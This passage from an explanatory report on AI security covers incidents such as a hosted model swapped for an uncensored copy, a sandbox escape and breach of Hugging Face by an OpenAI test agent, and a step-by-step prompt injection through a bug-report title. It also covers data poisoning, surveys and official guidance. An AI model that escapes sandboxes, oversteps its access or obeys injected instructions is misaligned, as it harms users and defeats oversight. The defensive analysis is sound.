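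The update still has to reach users. The entry *CVE-2026-24747* in the security tracker for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable even though a fix exists. One of those releases contains PyTorch 2.6.0, the version that fixed the 2025 flaw. Maintainers do most of the work of writing a patch, but each operator has to check which version they have and replace it. Until then, the operator's customers bear part of the risk.

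A patch can't repair a model that has already been trained with altered code. A company that discovered a backdoor in the code that computes its training loss could restore the correct version in minutes, but it would still have to retrain or fine-tune every model it had trained with the altered version.

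## Recorded attacks on AI systems in use

Most known attacks on AI models are researchers' experiments. Records of attacks on working systems are less complete, because the victim usually decides how much to publish, but they are still the best evidence of how real intruders get in. Several of the better-documented cases date from the second half of 2026.

### A model swapped on a company's own servers

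Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of model tampering. Prime Intellect sells online access to open-weight models that it runs on its own computers, including V4.1 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At 01:24 UTC on November 8, an intruder replaced a running copy of V4.1 Flash with an abliterated version, which no longer refused harmful requests. The altered model answered customers for a little over 53 hours, until 06:35 on November 10.

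The intruder didn't need to train anything, because somebody had already published abliterated weights for this model. They left the rest of the setup alone, including the template that formats conversations and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Prime Intellect later ran the altered weights through three sets of harmful requests:

| Test | Refusals by the original model | Refusals by the altered model |
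|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The swap showed no effect on two tests of ability, one made up of difficult science questions and the other measuring how well a model uses tools and follows rules. An operator who regularly asked the model questions with known answers would notice a bit flip that ruined the model, but would have missed this swap.

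A few harmful test requests would have exposed the alteration. Suppose the operator sends five requests like those in JailbreakBench and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than three. If the answers are independent, the original model would cause a false alarm in about one in 13,000 checks, and the altered model would go undetected in about one in 100,000. Hourly checks would have cut the exposure from 53 hours to about one. But the check detects only changes that affect its test requests, so a model with a hidden trigger would pass.

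Comparing a hash of the weights in use with the hash of DeepSeek's original file would catch any replacement, however the new model behaves. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, quotes an email from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to companies such as Prime Intellect. According to the email, "an attacker with administrative access made the swap." Someone with that access might also be able to switch off a check running on the same machines, so the check would have to run from a separate system.

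In its notice, Prime Intellect doesn't explain how the intruder obtained this access or how anyone noticed the swap. OpenRouter emailed the affected customers, and the story became public when one of them, a developer, posted the email. Faisal reports that traffic began moving back to the original model at 05:38 on November 10. The endpoint, the address to which customers send requests, has answered no requests since early on November 13, after the company took out of service the cluster of computers behind it. Prime Intellect published its notice on November 19 and advised customers who had relied on the model's refusals to review the answers they received. It hasn't disclosed how many requests the altered model answered.

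The swap probably made no difference to a customer who used the model to summarise reports, but a company that offered the model to the public and relied on it to refuse dangerous requests lost that protection for two days without knowing.

The case is also relevant to the objection that protecting weights is pointless once an attacker controls the server. This attacker could apparently have done much more, but Prime Intellect found no evidence that they had recorded customers' requests, reached other models or taken any passwords or keys. The attacker had installed a proxy, a program that passes messages between other programs. The investigators recovered every version of it, and none read or copied the content of requests. If that assessment holds, the damage came almost entirely from the changed weights, and a separate check on the weights would have limited it, while inspecting DeepSeek's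 training data would not have helped.

### Break-ins around the model

Also on November 8, an intruder got into servers belonging to NEAR AI, which sells private access to AI models. Neither company has reported a link between the two attacks. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, one of the open-source inference servers in which Oligo Security had earlier found unsafe message handling. The flaw let the intruder run their own code on one server and move from there to other systems.

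They downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. They could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode, which uses special hardware to hide data from the company that owns the computer. But the inference software has to read a request to answer it, so an attacker who controls that software can read it too.

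NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to SGLang's developers, which suggests that no official patch existed at the time of the attack. If so, even an operator who installed every update promptly would have been vulnerable. NEAR AI reported no change to any model, and the confirmed harm was a loss of privacy.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 could have affected far more people, because so many developers download models and datasets from the site. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported on July 20 that an AI agent had broken into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Two days later, *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted the agent was its own.

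*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the agent first broke into a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off, on the cloud company Modal's platform. It launched the wider attack from there and compromised accounts at four services.

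Access to these systems isn't evidence that the agent altered any stored model or dataset, so the breach counts as an attack on infrastructure, not as a known case of data poisoning or model tampering. It does expose a weakness in relying on hashes, because an intruder who can change both a file and the hash displayed next to it can make the two match. A user could still detect the change if they had recorded the original hash before the break-in, or if the publisher had signed the file with a secret key stored elsewhere.

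### What Twitter users did to Tay

The best-known attack on a model through its data came much earlier, in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users bombarded it with racist and abusive messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack.

The evidence only partly supports the common description of Tay as a case of data poisoning. Some of the worst posts came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. Those posts required no learning, so they were closer to an abuse of run-time input. Other offensive posts appeared without such a request, so earlier conversations had probably influenced Tay. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the two effects.

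Tay is also a poor guide to how easily a company would notice poisoning today. The attackers wanted attention, and the chatbot posted the results in public within hours. Someone who plants a backdoor in a language model wants it to go unnoticed. Developers now usually collect conversations and filter them before training on any, which gives them time to remove abuse but delays the signs of an attack that gets through.

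### The Pravda network and the chatbots that cite it

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in 2024. Few people visit the sites, and in early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that they might really be meant for the programs that gather text for AI models. It estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

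NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and as a propagandist would. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles. Later that year, researchers writing in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found lower rates, with about 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to the network's sites. These references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources had covered.

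The two results differ partly because NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and because some of its prompts were designed to get bad answers. Its 33% therefore measures how chatbots perform in a deliberately difficult test, not how often ordinary users encounter this propaganda.

The links show that some chatbots found the network's pages through web search and used them in their answers. In those cases the pages were run-time input, and the models' weights may have been unaffected. A chatbot's operator can stop this without retraining the model by excluding the sites from its search results.

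An effect on training is suspected but not proven. Proving it would require showing that a model repeats the claims with web search turned off, and that a similar model trained without the network's pages does not. Outsiders can't make that second comparison for a commercial model. A false claim may also have reached the training data from other websites, or from news reports that debunked it.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If the average article were 500 tokens long, 3.6 million articles would contain 1.8 billion tokens. In a training text of 11 trillion tokens, that is

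1,800,000,000 / 11,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016, or 0.016%.

This share is about a sixth of the 0.1% that Graf and colleagues used to shift small models' preferences between companies. Filters that delete duplicates would reduce it further, because the network copies much of its material. However, the network's share of the text on a particular subject probably matters more. If the network has written nearly everything available about an invented event, a model may have nothing better to learn from.

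### An instruction hidden in a bug report

Prompt injection has also done damage. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit to its GitHub page. The agent read each report's title and could run commands. In February 2026, an attacker used instructions hidden in a title to steal the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its software.

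The attack went through several steps:

1. A report's title contained an instruction to install a software package that the attacker had prepared.
2. The agent obeyed, and the package planted files in a store of temporary files that Cline's other automated jobs also used.
3. The job that published new versions loaded those files, which gave the attacker its publishing credentials.
4. The attacker released a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers.

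People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw isn't malicious software, so the harm was fairly small, but an attacker with the same access could have distributed software that stole passwords. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had publicly disclosed the weakness about a week earlier. Cline then shut down the vulnerable agent, but one of the publishing credentials remained valid.

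This attack started with one line of text from a stranger and ended with altered software on other people's computers, so recording it only as an attack on data or only as an attack on code would be misleading. It did not involve the model's weights or training data. David C's rule would have stopped it at the second step, because an agent reading a stranger's report would have had only a stranger's privileges and could not have written to the shared store.

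### Copying a model by asking it questions

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about large-scale distillation, a technique for copying an AI model's capabilities through queries. The copier sends the model many questions, records the answers and uses them to train another model. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller ones that take less computing power to run. It becomes theft, or at least a breach of contract, when a competitor does it against the provider's rules.

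In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so anyone trying to detect this kind of collection has to look for patterns across many accounts.

Copying a model breaches its confidentiality, because someone learns what they are not entitled to know, but leaves its integrity intact. The training data, code and weights do not change, and customers get the same answers as before. The developer bears most of the loss, because a rival has obtained some of the results of expensive training for much less money.

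The agencies' warning is therefore not evidence for or against data tampering being the main danger, even though the copier uses the model's answers as data. Checking datasets for poison and comparing hashes of the weights would not prevent or reveal the copying. A copy could make later tampering with inputs easier, because an attacker could use it as the stand-in model for a transfer attack on the original. But no recorded case shows that the companies Anthropic accused did this.

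### Two million prompts with bait

Stolen information is easier to trace than a poisoned model. In a 2026 experiment reported by Moore (2026) in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing decoys known as canary tokens. The decoys included keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service that appeared to work. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that every prompt had its own decoys, so when somebody tried to use one, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

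The test ran from July to November. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, intruders had broken into at least three of the companies that run the models, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. Some prompts, including ones marked not to be stored, had reached resellers and other firms that should not have seen them.

This method can find a small leak. Suppose a thief copies one prompt in a thousand from a company to which the researchers have sent 5,000. The thief gets five decoys on average, and the chance that they get none is

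0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067, or 0.7%.

The researchers can detect a theft only if the thief tries one of the stolen keys, so they will miss anyone who only reads the prompts or recognises the bait. There may therefore have been more than the three known break-ins.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) is the company's notice to its customers about a leak of customer prompts. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent working for the company put an access credential into public code on GitHub. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, that Together AI had kept for testing. An intruder downloaded the prompts, along with five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

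According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company then stopped using three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its list of services that promise not to store prompts. It removed some of the 125 as a precaution, without evidence against them, so the number isn't a count of breaches. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers. This shifts the work of detection from each provider's customers, few of whom could send two million test prompts, to a company that can do it for all of them.

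### Why a count of incidents can mislead

An incident database could in principle show which part of an AI system attackers use most, but the two best-known public collections serve other purposes. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI, including accidents that involved no attack. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, breaks its case studies into steps, so they can be sorted by how the attacker got in. But it includes researchers' exercises alongside real incidents, and its editors select cases that illustrate a technique, so a tally would largely reflect which cases they found instructive.

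A table of recent and historical cases has the same limitation, but it shows how the sorting works:

| Case | How the attacker got in | What the attacker changed or took |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Public conversations | The chatbot's posts, and probably some of what it learned |
| Pravda network, since about 2022 | Public web pages | Some chatbots' answers, through web search |
| Cline, February 2026 | The title of a problem report | A published version of the software |
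| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A break-in launched from a sandbox at Modal | Access to production systems |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | A flaw in SGLang | User details, chat histories and logs |
| Prime Intellect, November 2026 | Administrative access | The model's weights |
| Together AI, disclosed November 2026 | A credential in public code | Copies of customers' prompts |

Three of the seven cases began with text that anyone could write, so they could count as data attacks under the broad definition of data. Under the narrow definition, only Tay probably qualifies, though the Pravda network would also qualify if someone proved that it affected training. The other four cases began with access to computers or accounts. The seven cases are not a random sample, so their proportions don't show how common each kind of attack is.

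Even a complete list of published incidents would be biased, because it would include only attacks that somebody notices and makes public. Suppose that in one year attackers swap 20 models, victims notice 80% of the swaps, and half of those victims publish. The list will show eight swaps. Suppose attackers also successfully poison 200 models, developers notice 1% of these cases, and half of those developers publish. The list will show one poisoning. Swaps will look eight times as common as poisoning, when poisoning is really ten times as common.

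These numbers are invented, and the same list would fit a world with only two poisoned models, where both victims noticed and one published. Telling the two worlds apart requires an independent estimate of how often developers notice poisoning. The small number of recorded cases is therefore neither proof that the risk is low nor evidence that it is high.

People probably notice model swaps much more often than data poisoning. An intruder who swaps a model has to log in, copy a large file and start a program. Prime Intellect could examine disks, memory and records of the intruder's sessions afterwards. Someone who poisons a web page never accesses the developer's computers. By the time the model is in use, the page may have changed, and if the backdoor is rarely used, nobody has a reason to investigate.

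Decoys don't solve the problem of backdoors, because only the attacker knows the trigger. They work against thieves because a thief has to use what they stole, and the defender knows exactly what to watch for.

The Dragos test is also a reason to be cautious about Semgrep's observation that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-weight model. Three companies failed to notice intruders on their own systems, where ordinary security tools should work, and poisoning is usually harder to detect. The test revealed those intruders once somebody looked in the right way, but nobody has yet run a comparable search for poisoned models in use.

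Incomplete disclosure also leaves gaps in the public record. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, OpenRouter noted that some affected providers had published nothing, and by December 1 it had not named the three it removed. Customers received private notices, but anyone compiling a public database could not record which companies these were or how the intruders got in.

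## What practitioners report and what official guidance asks of them

Victims of an attack often publish little about it but may say more in an anonymous survey. Researchers can also use surveys to learn what the people who build and run AI systems fear and where they put their effort.

### Early fears, and early trust in the algorithms

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. They asked which single attack on a machine-learning system would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose theft of the model, and two chose adversarial examples. Nobody chose attacks through the supply chain or through flaws in other people's software.

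The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that poisoning was the top answer because Tay was famous. One financial company said it worried about an "attack like Tay" on the system that recommended products to its customers.

Many of the security analysts also assumed that the algorithms in libraries such as PyTorch were already secure against manipulation, because large companies had released them. This assumption is the weakest premise of the case for securing data first. It is wrong for adversarial examples, which easily fool models that have had only ordinary training. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service tended to leave protection against manipulation to the provider.

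Few of the 28 were doing much about any of these attacks. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff. One analyst worried mainly about phishing emails and malware, and found attacks on machine learning "futuristic" by comparison.

### What people meant when they reported an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented one of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened. Only five, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks specific to machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

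Of those five, three involved manipulated inputs, though the two people who described errors in self-driving vehicles doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose. The other two involved poisoning. In one, workers who labelled training data for a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them, and a hash would not have exposed the sabotage.

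Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about the most pressing security challenge before naming any attacks. Data came up most often, with 52 mentions, against 35 for ordinary computer security and 21 for attacks specific to machine learning. But many of the 52 were about leaks, patient records or sharing data safely, and others were just the phrase "data security". Only seven answers in the whole survey mentioned poisoning. Practitioners who rank data as their top concern may well be worried about someone reading it rather than changing it.

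The researchers also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some said they were highly concerned about it.

### Which parts outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report a later survey that covered access instead of fear. They questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about one AI project each.

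| Part of the system | No access | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Run-time input | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| The model's answers | 37% | 49.1% |

The remaining respondents gave other answers or none. About the same number of these systems gave outsiders access to training data as to models, and about six times as many let outsiders send input. The comparison is rough because outsiders with access to a published model can normally copy it but not overwrite the original.

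Outsiders also have indirect routes, which the table leaves out. Among respondents who kept their final training data closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, and 47% had taken none. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that others had trained, and 88.8% used open-source code.

Grosse and colleagues noted that 13 of 16 earlier poisoning studies assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, a level of access they found to be rare in practice. This finding is less reassuring than it seemed in 2023, because Souly and colleagues have since planted a backdoor with a tiny fraction of that share.

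### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys are larger, but companies that sell security products or advice ran most of them. Gartner (2025), a research and consulting company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. Over the previous year, 32% of their organisations had faced an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 29% on the infrastructure behind their generative AI applications.

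Data poisoning looks nearly as common in a survey for IO, which sells a platform for managing security and legal compliance. Of 3,001 security managers in Britain and the United States, 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) names Censuswide as the polling company.

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 2 of 139 people described poisoning, whereas a true rate of 26% would have produced about 36. Some difference is unsurprising, because AI use grew quickly between the two surveys and IO surveyed security managers instead of machine-learning practitioners. But most poisoning is very hard to detect, so it is doubtful that a quarter of organisations detected it within a year. Managers might also have counted other problems as poisoning, such as a chatbot repeating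 a false web page or accidental errors in a dataset. In the earlier survey, the number of reported incidents fell from 24 to five when people had to describe them, and IO's 26% would probably fall too if its respondents had to describe their incidents.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). These figures don't apply to companies in general, because the sample includes only organisations that had a breach.

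The most common causes of the AI breaches were in the systems around the model. IBM attributes 27% to compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (interfaces between programs) and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, adds that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open-source or a proprietary model. The 92% in the title would be stronger evidence if IBM had also reported how many companies without an AI breach lacked basic access controls.

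Security leaders' concerns have shifted towards data leaks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 61% were most concerned about exposing sensitive data, 56% about breaking data security rules and other policies, and 51% about misuse of AI tools. Organisations' defences reflect these concerns. In *The Attack Surface*, a survey by the security company Darktrace, 60% of organisations controlled who could use AI tools and 54% used software to prevent data leaks. Fewer monitored models for changes in behaviour (42%) or filtered prompts and other inputs and outputs (34%).

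### Attackers who take the easy route

Practitioners have a good argument for ignoring the attacks that researchers study most. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

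Their explanation is economic. An attacker chooses the method that works with the least effort, and a sensible defender prepares for the most likely attacks. Academic researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

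A model is also only one part of a working system. Facebook's spam detection combined machine learning with other methods in several layers, and the early layers blocked attackers who sent many similar requests. Because the system didn't respond immediately, attackers could not easily tell which change had worked. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally cannot query at all.

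Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not prove the claim in their title. The absence of gradient attacks from a database of publicly reported harm is weak evidence that attackers don't use them, since a victim who sees a wrong answer rarely learns how the attacker produced it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) still finds "relatively few documented operational incidents" compared with the large academic literature.

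The attacks of 2026 mostly fit the economic argument. The intruder at Prime Intellect used altered weights that someone else had published, and the attacker who compromised Cline put an instruction in a report's title. But the argument depends on what attacks cost, and that is falling. Once an AI agent can plant a backdoor in a model's weights for less than $30, a sophisticated method may also be cheap. The argument also doesn't favour securing data first, because the cheapest route is often a stolen password or a badly configured server.

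### How far the surveys can be trusted

People who answer a survey about AI security may differ from those who ignore it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, invited 1,838 developers who use public models and received 95 responses, about 5%. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about adversarial attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, they had only 12 respondents, some of whom they recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity.

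Practitioners also worry about attacks they have seen in the news, as the mentions of Tay suggest, and they feel more confident when code is labeled as secure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* surveyed about 60 people on how comfortable they would feel running each of several short programs that load a shared model. Their ratings changed significantly when a program had a visible security feature, such as PyTorch's loading option, which has failed twice.

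Unnoticed attacks are the hardest problem. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. The three companies that learned of intruders only from Dragos would have truthfully reported finding none in any survey in the summer of 2026.

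### The ten measures

The NSA and its partners recommend ten practices in *AI Data Security*, their May 2025 guidance, which treats data as the way to manipulate a model's logic. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

| Measure | Main effect on data | Equally useful for weights? |
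|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from | Lowers the risk that data were harmful at the start | Partly |
| 2. Check hashes in storage and transit | Exposes changes | Yes |
| 3. Sign the original and every revision | Exposes changes and identifies who approved them | Yes |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Makes unauthorised changes harder | Yes |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Makes unauthorised changes and leaks harder | Yes |
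| 6. Encrypt data | Prevents leaks; some methods also expose changes | Yes |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Makes break-ins harder | Yes |
| 8. Use privacy techniques | Hides personal details | Mostly no |
| 9. Erase old drives securely | Prevents leaks | Yes |
| 10. Reassess risks regularly | Finds gaps in the other measures | Yes |

Eight of the ten recommendations work on any stored file, so they would protect a file of model weights as well as they protect a dataset. Only the first deals directly with whether the data were harmful when they arrived, and the agencies qualify it by recommending authoritative sources "to the extent possible". The second half of that recommendation, a signed log that lets people add entries but not change old ones, protects the record of where the data came from but can't show whether the original source was honest.

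Differential privacy, one of the privacy techniques, has an unexpected security benefit because it works like the defence that stopped Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's poisoned examples, though that defence did not stop their altered loss code.

The agencies say more about harmful data in the chapters that follow the ten measures. They tell organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in, remove statistical oddities, and demand certificates from suppliers. Three of their suggestions look weaker in the light of other evidence:

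- They advise adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues later found that clean data may barely weaken a backdoor, or even activate one.
- For web data, they suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning more expensive for someone who controls a single page, but the Pravda network already publishes the same claims on many sites.
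- They say that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural shifts in its input, and abrupt ones from an attacker. A backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

The agencies also recommend having several distinct models agree on an answer. Levine and Feizi's guarantee for such voting holds only if the models share no training data, a condition the guidance leaves out.

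### Protecting the weights

*AI Data Security* has a narrow subject, but it builds on earlier joint guidance that covers weights. That guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), advises organisations to isolate stored weights, restrict the interfaces that can reach them, and use hashes and signatures to check a model's files. General adoption has been slow. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a proposal to sign models and attach verified records of their origin, as software developers do with packages, but lists integrity checks among the unresolved problems.

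The best-known estimate of how hard it is to secure a model's weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal the weights and defined five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop most operations by the most capable states. Some of their advice is simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them. The highest level would require completely isolated networks and new hardware that lets a model answer questions without releasing its weights. They suggested this work might take around five years.

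That estimate is for theft, which is a harder problem than tampering because copying the weights doesn't change their hash. A company could therefore have a way to detect replaced weights, which takes a few minutes of computing, long before it could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying them. Limiting access helps against both theft and tampering.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers attacks on data, models and inputs, without ranking data above models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned "pre-trained components", adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

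"Pre-trained components" would include a doctored model that a company downloads and fine-tunes. The phrase doesn't clearly cover replacing the weights of a finished model on a server, as an intruder did at Prime Intellect, but the general duty to withstand interference does.

Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because systems differ in which parts outsiders can reach. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans and lets nobody else query it has little reason to defend against black-box attacks. A company could also use the phrase to argue that an expensive defence was not appropriate in its case.

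None of this binds makers of high-risk systems yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Who has to vouch for what

The NSA and its partners give dataset curators the first duty. Curators should publish a hash of every item, periodically download the items again to check for changes, and certify "to the best of their ability" that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate at publication. An ordinary program can do the first two. But no curator can check billions of web pages for falsehoods or well-disguised poison, so the certificate can only mean that the curator tried.

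The agencies ask developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, to filter their data and certify that it contained no "known compromised data". A developer who never checked for poisoned data could truthfully make that certification. The agencies acknowledge that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't prescribe exact methods. They also suggest that developers describe their filters and supply test results, which is more useful because an outsider could repeat the tests.

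The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, should demand and review these certificates but usually can't verify them. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that uses an image model to process returned goods. Fraudsters might exploit the model's weaknesses, and the shop can decide how to use the model but had no say in its training. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether deployers are doing their part. Saeri and colleagues estimate from the public documents of 200 large companies that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest acknowledge no AI risk.

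A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and passes it on is in an especially awkward position, because its customers will ask about data it never saw. The agencies tell organisations to track the training data behind each generation of a model. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of model publishers and 31.4% of users traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. Some couldn't have gone further, because nobody had documented the original model.

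Under the AI Act, the duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the company that puts the high-risk system on the market. Article 25 requires the provider's suppliers to share the necessary information under a written agreement, but it exempts people who publish free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A provider who builds on a volunteer's open-source library is therefore responsible for the library's security but has no right to the volunteer's help.

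Hosts, the companies that run models for others, could check the most with the least effort, since they can hash the weights in use and their customers can't. But the agencies explicitly assign duties to curators, data consumers and model developers, not to hosts. Article 15 applies to a host only indirectly, when the provider of a high-risk system rents its services. A customer who wants regular proof that the host is running the right weights has to ask for it in the contract.
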